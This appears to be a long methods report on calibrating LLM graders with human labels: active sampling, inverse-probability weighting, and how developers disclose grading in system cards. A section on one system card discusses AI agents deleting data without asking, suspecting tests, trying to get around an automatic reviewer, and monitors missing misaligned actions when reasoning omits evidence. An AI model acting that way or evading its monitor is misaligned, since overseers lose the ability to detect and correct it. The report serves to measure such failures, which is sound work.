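A developer who wants a better grader usually collects labels where the grader is least certain. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to search engines, which researchers test on large sets of documents that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant to a query. A language model first gives a probability for each level of relevance. A person then labels the document whose two most likely levels are closest in probability. The system uses that label to recalibrate the model's probabilities, and this repeats until the budget runs out. The recalibrated model then labels the remaining documents.

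On four collections of 60,000 to 311,000 query-document pairs, this method ranked the search engines closer to their order under full human labelling than other methods did, at almost every budget. The recalibration matters because Llama 3.1 70B's raw probabilities of relevance were often quite different from the true share of relevant documents, so the documents that looked most uncertain weren't always the most useful to label.

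Choosing items this way can also make results worse. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, using a pool of material that a language model had filtered for relevance. Two selection rules, Core-Set and BADGE, did worse than random selection, probably because the filtered pool had little of the variety these rules rely on.

### Why difficult cases distort a score

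Suppose a grader has scored 1,000 responses. It misgrades 2% of the 900 easy ones and 40% of the 100 hard ones, which makes 58 errors, or 5.8%. The developer can afford 100 human labels and gives hard responses a higher chance of receiving one. In this example, a response's chance of going to a human rater, called its inclusion probability, is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected error rate, for reasons explained below.

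| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Grader's error rate | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Inclusion probability | 7.4% | 33.2% | 10% |
| Expected human labels | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Expected errors found | 1.3 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Weight of each label | 13.5 | 3.0 | – |
| Weighted errors | 18 | 40 | 58 |

The raters find errors in 14.6% of their sample, two and a half times the true rate, because hard responses make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of all responses. The developer can remove this bias by weighting each label by 1 divided by its inclusion probability. Each labelled easy response then counts as 13.5 responses and each hard one as 3, which recovers the true total of 58 errors.

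Weighting works only if every response had some chance of selection. If the developer sent the 100 most uncertain responses to the raters, all of them would be hard and the observed error rate would be 40%. No weights could correct this, since the sample would include no easy responses. The method of Takehi and colleagues selects documents this way, so its human labels can improve a grader but can't provide an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

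### The active inference estimator

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with the grader's scores on all the responses:

estimate = average over all responses of [grader score + (human label − grader score) / inclusion probability].

The second term is zero for any response that people didn't label. If a response has a one-in-three chance of being labeled, the formula adds three times the grader's error a third of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to the error itself. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how inaccurate the grader is. When all inclusion probabilities are equal, the formula reduces to the simple form of PPI.

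Suppose the grader passes 72% of the 1,000 responses. People label 67 easy responses and 33 hard ones, and find that the grader wrongly passed 1 easy response and 10 hard ones, and wrongly failed 3 hard ones. Each easy label has a weight of 13.5 and each hard label a weight of 3.0, so the correction is (−1 × 13.5 − 10 × 3.0 + 3 × 3.0) / 1,000, or about −3.5 points, and the estimated pass rate is 68.5%. Without weights, the net error of 8 in 100 labels would give a correction of −8 points and an estimate of 64%.

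Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the estimate as

variance = (1/n) × {variance of human labels + average of [(human label − grader score)² × (1/π − 1)]},

where n is the number of responses and π is the inclusion probability. Only the second part depends on which responses people label. With a uniform π of 10%, its average is 0.058 × 9 = 0.522. With the probabilities in the table it is 0.305, about two fifths lower. Uniform sampling would need about 160 labels instead of 100 to match that.

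*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) explains that the best inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For pass/fail labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the grader is wrong. Sampling in proportion to that chance, without the square root, would send about 31 easy and 69 hard responses to the raters, but the variance would be exactly the same as with uniform sampling. The few labelled easy responses would each have a weight of 29, and the noise they added would cancel the benefit of extra labels on hard ones.

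### How many labels to buy

Zrnic and Candès take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, instead derive it from the prices of human and automated ratings. Their simplest policy gives every response the same inclusion probability:

p = √[(grader cost / human cost) × E / (V − E)],

where E is the average squared difference between the grader's scores and the human labels, and V is the variance of the human labels. If E is nearly as large as V or larger, the grader isn't worth using and people should label everything.

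In the earlier example of assistant A under the stricter rubric, V was 0.21 and E was 0.16. If one human label costs as much as 100 grader calls, p is 18%, and the developer would spend 15% less than with human labels alone for the same precision. If the grader erred on only 5% of responses, p would be 5.6% and the developer would save 67%. These figures assume that the developer can generate as many responses as the policy requires.

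The active version of the policy sets a separate probability for each response:

π = the smaller of γ × √u and 1,

where u is the grader's expected squared error on that response. The multiplier γ depends on the two prices, the variance of the human labels and how the errors are distributed. People label every response whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the developer finds the best threshold by trying a range of values.

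None of these quantities is known until people have labelled some responses. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried transferring the settings from a related dataset. They also tried having the expensive rater label the first 200 responses and estimating the settings from those labels.

The transferred settings gave the largest savings. On Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget of a baseline that used only the expensive rater to estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 points. The policy needed about 50% when the data was restricted to the easiest and hardest quarters of the comparisons.

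These results don't show how much human work the policy saves, because the "human" label for each comparison was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. On the full set, the active policy was only slightly better than random labelling at the best fixed rate, so most of the saving did not come from choosing which responses to label. The same was true on AQA, a set of answers with cited evidence and real human labels. Active selection helped most on the restricted set, where difficulty varied more.

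The researchers also calculated how well the policy would perform if it knew the grader's true error on each response, and it often performed much better with that knowledge. The main obstacle is therefore predicting where the grader will be wrong.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

The easiest way to predict a grader's errors is to ask it how confident it is. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this with 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how often each side would come up in 100 rolls, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2.

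| Information in the description | Average error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Which way the die leans | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model was most confident when it had no information, perhaps because it treated an undescribed die as fair. Telling it only that the die was weighted reduced its confidence to almost zero but did not change its error. Across individual dice, errors were slightly larger when confidence was higher, and collecting more labels for low-confidence dice was no better than collecting them for dice chosen at random.

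Dice are an unusual test, but Lail found a similar problem with human judgments. The model had to predict the distribution of labels that 100 people gave to each of the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. Its average confidence was above 90, but its error was about three times what sampling noise alone would produce.

Grader overconfidence is especially harmful in active labelling because it leads to very small inclusion probabilities and therefore very large weights. If a developer gives a response a 1% chance of a human label because the grader seemed certain, that label has a weight of 100. In a set of 1,000 responses, a single grading error revealed by such a label would move the estimated pass rate by 10 points.

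### Ignorance and disagreement

Even an accurate measure of a grader's uncertainty combines two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little information about how people would rate a response, so more human labels can resolve it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement among people about the response, which more labels would only confirm.

Lail separates the two with a simple model that treats the grader's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels. Suppose the grader predicts that half of raters would pass each of two responses, and each prediction is worth five labels. Nobody has rated the first response, while ten people have rated the second and split five to five. If one more person passes each response, the estimated pass rate rises from 50% to 58% for the first but only to 53% for the second. A new label is therefore more informative for the first,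 although both responses looked equally uncertain beforehand.

A common way to choose responses is by entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible labels. Entropy can't distinguish the two responses in this example. On ChaosNLI, Lail compared the ways of choosing a tenth of the items for further labelling. Each item started with zero to ten human labels.

| Items chosen first | Error removed |
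|---|---|
| Those with the most epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Those with the fewest labels | 14.3 |
| Those with the highest entropy | 8.2 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, but it was not measurably better than labelling the items with the fewest labels first. The model's estimate of the grader's trustworthiness was about the same for every item, so its ranking depended mostly on how many labels each item already had. The advantage over entropy disappeared at smaller budgets.

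The benefit would probably be small in an ordinary evaluation, where no response has human labels at the start. When Lail simulated items with equal numbers of labels and equally trustworthy predictions, the method's advantage over entropy was exactly zero. To be useful in an ordinary evaluation, the method would need to identify responses that are unfamiliar to the grader, and no public dataset yet allows a good test of that.

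The distinction also matters less for estimating an average score than for predicting individual ratings. If raters split evenly on a response, a single label is a noisy measure of their average opinion, and this noise increases the variance of the estimate just as a grading error does. A developer who wants a precise average may therefore have good reason to collect more labels on contested responses, even though those labels won't improve the grader.

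### Protection against bad uncertainty estimates

A developer who doubts the uncertainty estimates can use inclusion probabilities between the active and the uniform ones. The table applies this to the example with 900 easy and 100 hard responses. In the last column, the estimates wrongly mark all the hard responses as easy and 100 of the easy ones as hard.

| Inclusion probabilities | Change in variance if estimates are right | Change in variance if estimates are wrong |
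|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 0% |
| Active | −42% | +35% |
| Average of the two | −36% | +14% |

Averaging preserves most of the gain and removes more than half of the loss. Li and colleagues developed a method for choosing the mixture. It estimates the grader's errors from responses people have already labelled, then calculates which mixture would give the lowest variance. Because these estimates may also be wrong, the method assumes the worst errors within a chosen distance of them, which moves the mixture towards uniform sampling when the evidence is weak. With large samples and good enough error estimates, the result is no worse than either pure strategy.

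They tested the method on three tasks in which GPT-4o had labelled texts and stated its confidence: the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests, and misinformation in headlines. Sampling by stated confidence alone often gave wide confidence intervals. The robust method was almost never worse than uniform sampling and sometimes much better, but a poor choice of distance can still make it rely too little or too much on the stated confidence.

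*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces OPAL, which keeps the uncertainty scores but fits a smooth curve to convert them into inclusion probabilities, rather than assuming a straight line. It chooses the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the labelling budget. It can also target quantities other than an average. On chest X-rays, Ma and Candès compared the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below the age of 40. OPAL's estimate was as precise as one from up to nearly three times as many random labels used without a model, though part of this gain comes from the model's predictions rather than from the choice of labels. The tests covered medical images, social science and proteins, so OPAL's value for LLM graders remains to be shown.

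Another option is to replace stated confidence with a better signal, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. If a model answers "Paris", "the French capital" and "It's Paris", the wording varies but the semantic entropy is zero. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), sampling by semantic entropy beat uniform sampling on several benchmarks and came close to the best possible allocation.

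### Labels for measuring the grader

Sometimes a developer wants to know how well the grader agrees with people before using it. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which responses people should rate for this purpose.

1. Have the grader and several other models score all the responses.
2. Calculate the average agreement between the grader and the other models.
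3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size that the raters can label, and calculate the same average for each.
4. Have people label the subset whose average is closest to the one for all the responses.
5. Use those labels to calculate the grader's agreement with people.

The method assumes that if the grader's agreement with other models is typical on a subset, its agreement with people will be typical there too. The researchers tested it with five graders on 15 sets of human ratings, covering summaries, stories and medical texts. They used budgets of 5 to 50 labels and four measures of agreement, including Krippendorff's alpha. The method's average error was 18.7% lower than that of random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, it reduced the number of labels from 50 to 25, which would save $1,041.67 if an expert charges $500 an hour and spends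 five minutes on each label.

The gain is much less certain for a developer who runs the method only once. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had a smaller error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but it did better in only 54% of individual trials. It probably helps mainly by avoiding very unrepresentative subsets. The gains were largest at 5 or 10 labels, and by 50 labels the method beat random selection in only about half of the trials. Unell and colleagues also accept some bias in return for smaller errors, so the usual confidence intervals don't apply. A subset that seems typical based on model outputs may also not be typical of the mistakes the models all share.

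A developer who uses the Rogan-Gladen correction faces a different choice, because sensitivity depends on labels for good responses and specificity on labels for bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then dividing the rest according to

bad / good = (1 / raw pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

For assistant A, with a raw pass rate of 72%, a grader sensitivity of 0.9 and a grader specificity of 0.7, the ratio is 0.67. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals for 200 labels, alongside those for a much weaker assistant that gives a good response 10% of the time.

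| Division of 200 labels | Assistant A (70% good) | Weak assistant (10% good) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | ±8.3 points | ±13.6 points |
| Lee and colleagues' formula | ±8.2 points | ±11.2 points |
| Random sample | ±8.3 points | ±10.4 points |

The formula beats an equal division, which is the comparison Lee and colleagues make in their simulations. But it barely beats a random sample for assistant A, and it does worse than a random sample for the weak assistant, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1.

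It is also hard to apply, because the developer doesn't know which responses are good until people have labelled them. Selecting responses by the grader's verdicts would distort the measured error rates. If people labelled 100 of A's responses that the grader had passed and 100 that it had failed, they would measure a sensitivity of 78% instead of 90% and a specificity of 86% instead of 70%. Weighting each response by the inverse of its probability of being selected would correct this.

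Even a well-chosen sample can't make the correction worthwhile when the grader makes too many errors. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes. With every grader, using the human votes alone would have given a lower variance than the correction. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the correction was worthwhile even with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Adaptive ranking of models

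A developer who wants to rank models rather than score them also has to choose which models to compare. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) distinguishes finding the best model with few labels from measuring a fixed model precisely. If two assistants give equally good replies to a prompt, having humans rate those replies does little to show which assistant is better, so the most useful prompts are those where the replies differ in quality.

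Public leaderboards often have too few votes to separate similar models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that, in October 2026, the data behind Arena's mathematics ranking were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the first-place model. A leaderboard can collect more votes on closely matched pairs, but the pairs voted on are then no longer a random sample of all pairs.

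Comparing some pairs of models more often than others can produce a wrong ranking, even with unlimited votes. Leaderboards commonly give each model one score and predict the winner from the difference between two scores. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and the ranking depends on which pairs came up most often. Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by 1 divided by the probability of choosing that pair, then adds a grader's predictions to increase precision. It reduced costs by up to 53% in tests on artificial data. Sargent and colleagues also prove that unless the grader is perfect, the leaderboard must keep choosing some pairs at random.

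### When random sampling is the better choice

Many of these methods look good because researchers compare them with a simple random sample that ignores the grader's scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline, which sorts the responses by grader score, divides them into ten bins, and draws a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size. The estimate is the average of the bins' mean human labels, weighted by each bin's share of all responses. This method requires no uncertainty estimates or correction formula.

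They tested the method on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems from AQA, with people labelling a quarter of the responses. A simple random sample had 7% to 62% more squared error than the binned sample on the preference data, and almost three times as much for some of the question-answering systems. After binning, even the best possible linear correction, of the kind used in PPI, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Binning and PPI both exploit the relation between grader scores and human labels, so using one reduces the benefit of adding the other.

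Giving more labels to bins with higher predicted uncertainty lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human labels didn't vary in the five lowest bins, so moving labels elsewhere added no error. In the worst case, the grader gave every answer in the top bin a near-100% probability of being supported by its evidence, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. Because the predicted uncertainty was so low, the rule had cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5.

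Li and colleagues' robust sampling method, adapted to this setting, beat its own uniform baseline for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the binned sample for only four. A more cautious method used an initial round of labels to adjust the number of responses sampled from each bin. For 17 systems, this worked better than keeping the score-based numbers. However, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the initial labels influenced both the later sampling and the final estimate.

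Simple proportional sampling works well in the example of 900 easy and 100 hard responses. If all the grader's errors are false passes, labelling 90 randomly chosen easy responses and 10 randomly chosen hard ones gives a variance 28% lower than uniform sampling. That is about two thirds of the reduction from the square-root rule, and the developer needs to know only which group each response belongs to, not how often the grader errs in each group.

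A binned random sample is therefore a good default for estimating one model's score. With few labels, the developer should use fewer bins. Liu and colleagues found that with a budget of 100 labels, ten bins for each of four task types left most bins with only two labels, and five bins worked better. Giving some responses a higher chance of selection is worthwhile when earlier labels on similar responses show that the grader's errors are concentrated in kinds of responses it can identify.

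A simple random sample is better when the grader's scores have little relation to human judgments, or when the same labels will be used to measure several things. Suppose the developer chose the 67 easy and 33 hard responses based on the grader's safety errors, but the raters also score factuality, on which the grader errs equally often in both groups. The weighted factuality estimate would be unbiased, but the variance of its correction would be 27% higher than with 100 responses chosen uniformly at random.

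## What developers report about their grading pipelines

Developers describe their evaluations mainly in system cards or model cards, which accompany a new model and report its results on safety and ability tests. These cards often omit details a reader needs to judge a graded score: which grader produced it, how often people agreed with that grader, and whether the developer corrected for the grader's errors.

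### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate scores for safety, needless refusal, factuality and health. It also covers misalignment, which here means acting outside what the user or developer has authorised. The table lists some of the measures that depend on a grader.

| What OpenAI measures | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on difficult requests | Share of replies that don't breach policy | Not stated |
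| Factuality | Share of replies with any error, and share that repeat an error users had reported | Not stated |
| Health | HealthBench points, adjusted for length | Not stated |
| Misaligned actions in coding | Number of flags at each severity from 0 to 4 | OpenAI's own monitor |
| Reasoning about being graded or watched | Share of reasoning transcripts flagged | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Realism of simulated coding sessions | How often the grader takes the simulated session for the real one | GPT-5.6 Sol |

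Developers use fixed rules for much of the scoring in tests of dangerous abilities. A virology test gives credit only if the model selects every true statement and no false one. Several hacking tests hide a secret string on a computer and count the attack as successful if the model retrieves it. On one of these, ExploitGym, a model-based judge must also confirm that the attack used the intended weakness and not a shortcut. On another test, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public rule-based check couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, so the company had an agent investigate each attempt.

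The card doesn't mention a comparison with human labels for most of the graders in the table. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's test of the monitor that blocks dangerous biology and hacking requests, which used examples that subject experts had validated. The test provides some evidence about the monitor, but none about the graders that produced the safety and factuality scores.

People reviewed some individual verdicts. In two tests of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, the grader flagged one attempt to get around a restriction, and manual review found it was a false alarm. Reviewing only flagged cases can lower a reported failure rate but never raise it, because nobody looks for the failures the grader missed. On a test of whether agents ask for consent, OpenAI also examined cases that a monitor had apparently missed. Most were disagreements with the grader that supplied the "correct"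 labels, not misbehaviour that the model had hidden.

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some results. When attackers used known tricks to extract high-risk biology help, GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% of the time (3.6% to 8.1%) and Astra 97.3% (95.6% to 98.7%). These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not for grader error. If the grader mistook 3% of harmful replies for refusals, Sol's true rate would be about 2.9%, below its interval. An error of that size hardly affects the gap of over 90 points between these models, but it could easily create or hide a difference of two or three points between similar models.

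OpenAI adjusts some scores for refusals or length. On several biology tests, it also reports a score that counts refusals as successes, as an upper limit on what the model can do. On one of these tests, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters by which its average reply exceeds 2,000, and gains points for shorter replies. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The length adjustment stops a model from gaining by writing more, but it doesn't correct for disagreements between the grader and physicians. It's also less trustworthy for very short replies. GPT-6 Sol gained 6.1 points on the original HealthBench with replies averaging 977 characters, which OpenAI notes is below the range used to set the adjustment.

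### Misaligned actions in 54,218 coding tasks

One of the card's main claims is that Astra takes about half as many seriously misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was up to the last turn, and had both models write a new final turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated each turn's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

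The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at level 3 and 73 of Sol's. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically shift it by only about 10. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when the researchers excluded every task where either model had voiced that suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

A harder problem is that the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's misaligned actions than of Sol's. It judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning is shorter and often omits the evidence a monitor needs. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misaligned actions, Sol's true total would be 81. Astra's total would be the same if the monitor caught only 42% of its misaligned actions.

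A drop that large seems unlikely, because actions such as deleting data also leave traces in the model's commands, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's other tests. A smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement, but readers can't work out how much because OpenAI doesn't report a detection rate for either model on these tasks.

Human reviewers could narrow this down by checking all 107 flags, which would remove the false alarms. To find missed cases, they could start with the roughly 7,400 tasks on which Astra got a milder flag (level 1 or 2) and add a random sample of the remaining tasks. If they knew each task's chance of being selected, they could then estimate the true rate for each model. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases in the card.

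### Changing tests and relative scores

OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because graders, policies and test cases change. Even within the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol has two results on a test of whether it tries to get around an automatic reviewer. It tried in 5% of runs on the original version of the test and 7.3% on a slightly updated version with the same name three weeks later. OpenAI's September figures predate its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, which lists the tests that informed its risk ratings separately from tests run only for information.

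Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a safety score for one form could be quite wrong for the other, even if the grader made no mistakes.

Google's published safety results can be harder to interpret because they are relative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports internal safety results from automated rather than human evaluations, as increases or decreases in percentage points. A 2-point decrease could mean that failures halved, from 4% to 2%, or barely changed, from 40% to 38%. The Rogan-Gladen correction can be applied to a difference alone only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. Otherwise the developer needs both raw rates. Google has since released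 newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated October 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

### GDPval's grader

Benchmark papers can describe graders in more detail than system cards do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work products from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Experts from each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI also trained a grader to predict the experts' preferences. The grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

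OpenAI described the grader as experimental and less reliable than the experts, and it based its main results on the experts' judgments. That was sensible, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors favour one side. Suppose, leaving out ties, that a grader agrees with experts on 66 of 100 comparisons and disagrees on 34. If 17 of the errors favour the model and 17 favour the human, the model's win rate is correct. If 24 favour the model and 10 favour the human, the win rate is 14 points too high.

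### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors these tools with 21 evaluators. Each is a grader with a rubric for one type of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, praising too much, or breaking off mid-reply. The evaluators flag possible failures without blocking anything, and analysts use the flags to decide whether the product needs to change.

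In six months the LLM graders marked 140,000 of 2.5 million checks as failures, but a second model confirmed only 6% of those, so most of the flags wasted the analysts' time. The pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because a vendor had upgraded the grader's model.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes, in different combinations for different evaluators.

- Panels: the same model grades a reply up to five times, and the system flags the reply only if every run fails it. Grading stops at the first pass, so most replies still need only one call.
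- Grader models: the team chose a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgments of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 handles most checks of structure and mathematics.
- Softer rubrics: many rubrics now require the failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the reply. Others no longer fail a reply because of a single item on a checklist.

The old rubric for excessive praise shows why checklists caused problems. It failed any reply with three or more phrases of praise close together, even when the praise was specific and came with corrections. In the new version, the number of phrases is only supporting evidence.

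The team compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 artificial cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The two precision figures come from different audits. People checked all 88 of the later flags, but fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier flags and people assessed only the rest. This difference can't explain much of the improvement, because even if the rules had wrongly dismissed 100 real failures, the earlier precision would have been only about 3%.

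A more serious limitation is that Rohlfs and colleagues chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision may well be lower on new ones. The gain is also concentrated in simple failures. The two evaluators that check for malformed and truncated replies raised 30 flags, all correct, while the other 19 raised 58, of which 13 (22%) were correct. Some of the improvement also comes from a narrower definition of failure, because the softer rubrics don't count minor or debatable failures. That suits a team with too few analysts, but it doesn't mean the graders detect the original range of failures any better.

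The changes didn't work everywhere. Five other evaluators, which check whether a reply follows every instruction in a conversation, still flagged 2% to 21% of the cases. MagicSchool now thinks it would be better to write a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

### Why a set of severe cases can't give the miss rate

Stricter conditions for a flag can make graders miss real failures. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues built a set of 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The new versions of the evaluators caught all of them. The old versions had caught 73% to 100%, depending on the evaluator.

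This is useful evidence that the evaluators still work on obvious cases. But human reviewers had removed borderline cases from the set, and those are where requiring a unanimous panel reduces detection the most. The table shows the chance that a panel flags a violation, assuming the runs are independent.

| Type of violation | One run | Three runs, all must fail it | Five runs, all must fail it |
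|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Moderate | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| Borderline | 50% | 13% | 3% |

Suppose that 10% of the violations in real use are severe, 40% moderate and 50% borderline. A panel of three would catch 97% of the violations in a severe test set but only 36% of those in real use, where a single run would catch 67%. The real loss is probably smaller, because repeated runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The panel's catch rate in real use could be anywhere between 36% and 67%, and testing on severe cases alone can't show where. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their figure doesn't measure performance on moderate or borderline failures.

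The result was perfect partly because the team accepted only settings that caught every severe case for the four most serious types of failure, which include student safety and factual errors. Some of the models that wrote the cases also serve as graders, and they may recognise failures they would write themselves more easily than failures from real conversations. Some evaluators were also tested on only a few cases. Catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, even for cases of the same kind.

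OpenAI tests its automatic reviewer, a model that blocks unsafe commands from its agents, in a similar way. It had GPT-6 Astra edit real sessions so that an action became forbidden, making 30 cases for each of six categories. It then measured how many of these cases the reviewer caught and how many of 5,000 unedited requests from employees it blocked. Edited sessions are more realistic than invented ones, but they contain only the violations that OpenAI thought to create, in proportions it chose.

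People have to review replies that the graders passed to measure the real miss rate. MagicSchool considers failures too rare in real use to measure directly, and a small random sample would find few or none. Its system records replies on which the runs disagreed, and people could label a larger share of these. They would also have to sample replies that passed on the first run, because with a panel of three, 20% of the moderate violations in the table pass immediately and the system never grades them again. These make up about two fifths of the moderate violations that the panel misses.

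### What the published accounts disclose

The table compares the two accounts that describe a whole set of graders in use. "Not stated" means only that the document doesn't mention it, so the developer may still have done the work.

| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | MagicSchool's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grader named | For a few tests | Yes, for each evaluator |
| Prompt or rubric published | Part of one monitor's prompt; HealthBench is public | Excerpts only |
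| Human sample size | Not stated for the graders | All 88 later flags; number of earlier flags checked by people not stated |
| Agreement with human labels | Not stated for the graders | Not measured; precision of flags only |
| Correction for grader errors | Not stated; some scores adjusted for refusals or length | Not stated |
| Uncertainty given | 95% intervals for some tests | 95% lower bounds for the smallest and largest severe sets |
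| Item-level data released | Selected examples | Severe cases withheld; other cases not stated |

MagicSchool identifies its graders more fully than OpenAI does, but OpenAI gives more information about sampling error. An outsider couldn't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction or PPI to either set of results, because both methods require human labels for a sample that includes responses the grader passed. MagicSchool treats its rubrics as a trade secret and considers some of the severe cases unsuitable for publication, but it could still publish error rates for each evaluator.

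Neither account describes active labelling or a statistical correction based on human labels. MagicSchool calibrated its graders only in the sense of revising them, using flag counts and examples rather than a set of human ratings to match. Netflix's weekly human rescoring is closer to routine calibration, but Netflix doesn't use it to correct a published score.

Two detailed accounts are far too few to estimate how many developers use these methods, and some may use them without saying so. The evidence that active labelling and PPI work with LLM graders comes mainly from research papers, which usually test them on datasets that people have already labelled. A developer that used either method for a published score could show this by reporting how many responses people rated, how it chose those responses, and the score before and after the correction.

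## How far outsiders can verify the results

Independent verification means that someone the developer does not control checks the result. Without it, readers have to trust the developer, even if it publishes every detail of its grading. An outsider can learn a lot by collecting new responses and having people rate them, but very little by adding up the published scores again.

### Five checks

| Check | Access needed | What a pass shows |
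|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the average | The score of every response, the weights and any exclusions | The developer did the arithmetic correctly |
| Rerunning the grader | The prompts and responses, and the same grader with the same instructions and settings | The grader really gives these scores |
| Regrading | The prompts, responses, rubric and any reference answers | The scores don't depend on one grader or one group of raters |
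| Generating new responses | The tested model, and the test prompts or similar ones | The result holds for the model, not just for the responses the developer saved |
| Testing the rubric | Evidence from outside the test, such as whether users finished their tasks | The score measures what the developer says it measures |

Outsiders who recompute an average from the scores a developer releases may not detect that some scores were left out. Suppose the grader passes 7,200 of assistant A's 10,000 responses, but the developer excludes 400 of the failures as "technical errors" and reports 7,200 / 9,600 = 75% instead of 72%. An outsider who receives only the remaining 9,600 scores will also get 75%.

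Outsiders who rerun the grader can confirm that it produced the reported scores, but not that the scores are correct. They can learn more by having the same outputs regraded, especially by new human raters. Using a second model is cheaper, but Kohli found that it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Outsiders can often rerun an evaluation even when they can't recompute the developer's average, which is a weaker check. Anyone who pays for access to a model can generate new responses, but only the developer can release the scores behind its average. To rerun the evaluation, an outsider also needs to know how the developer ran the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed over 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or the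 prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports contained none.

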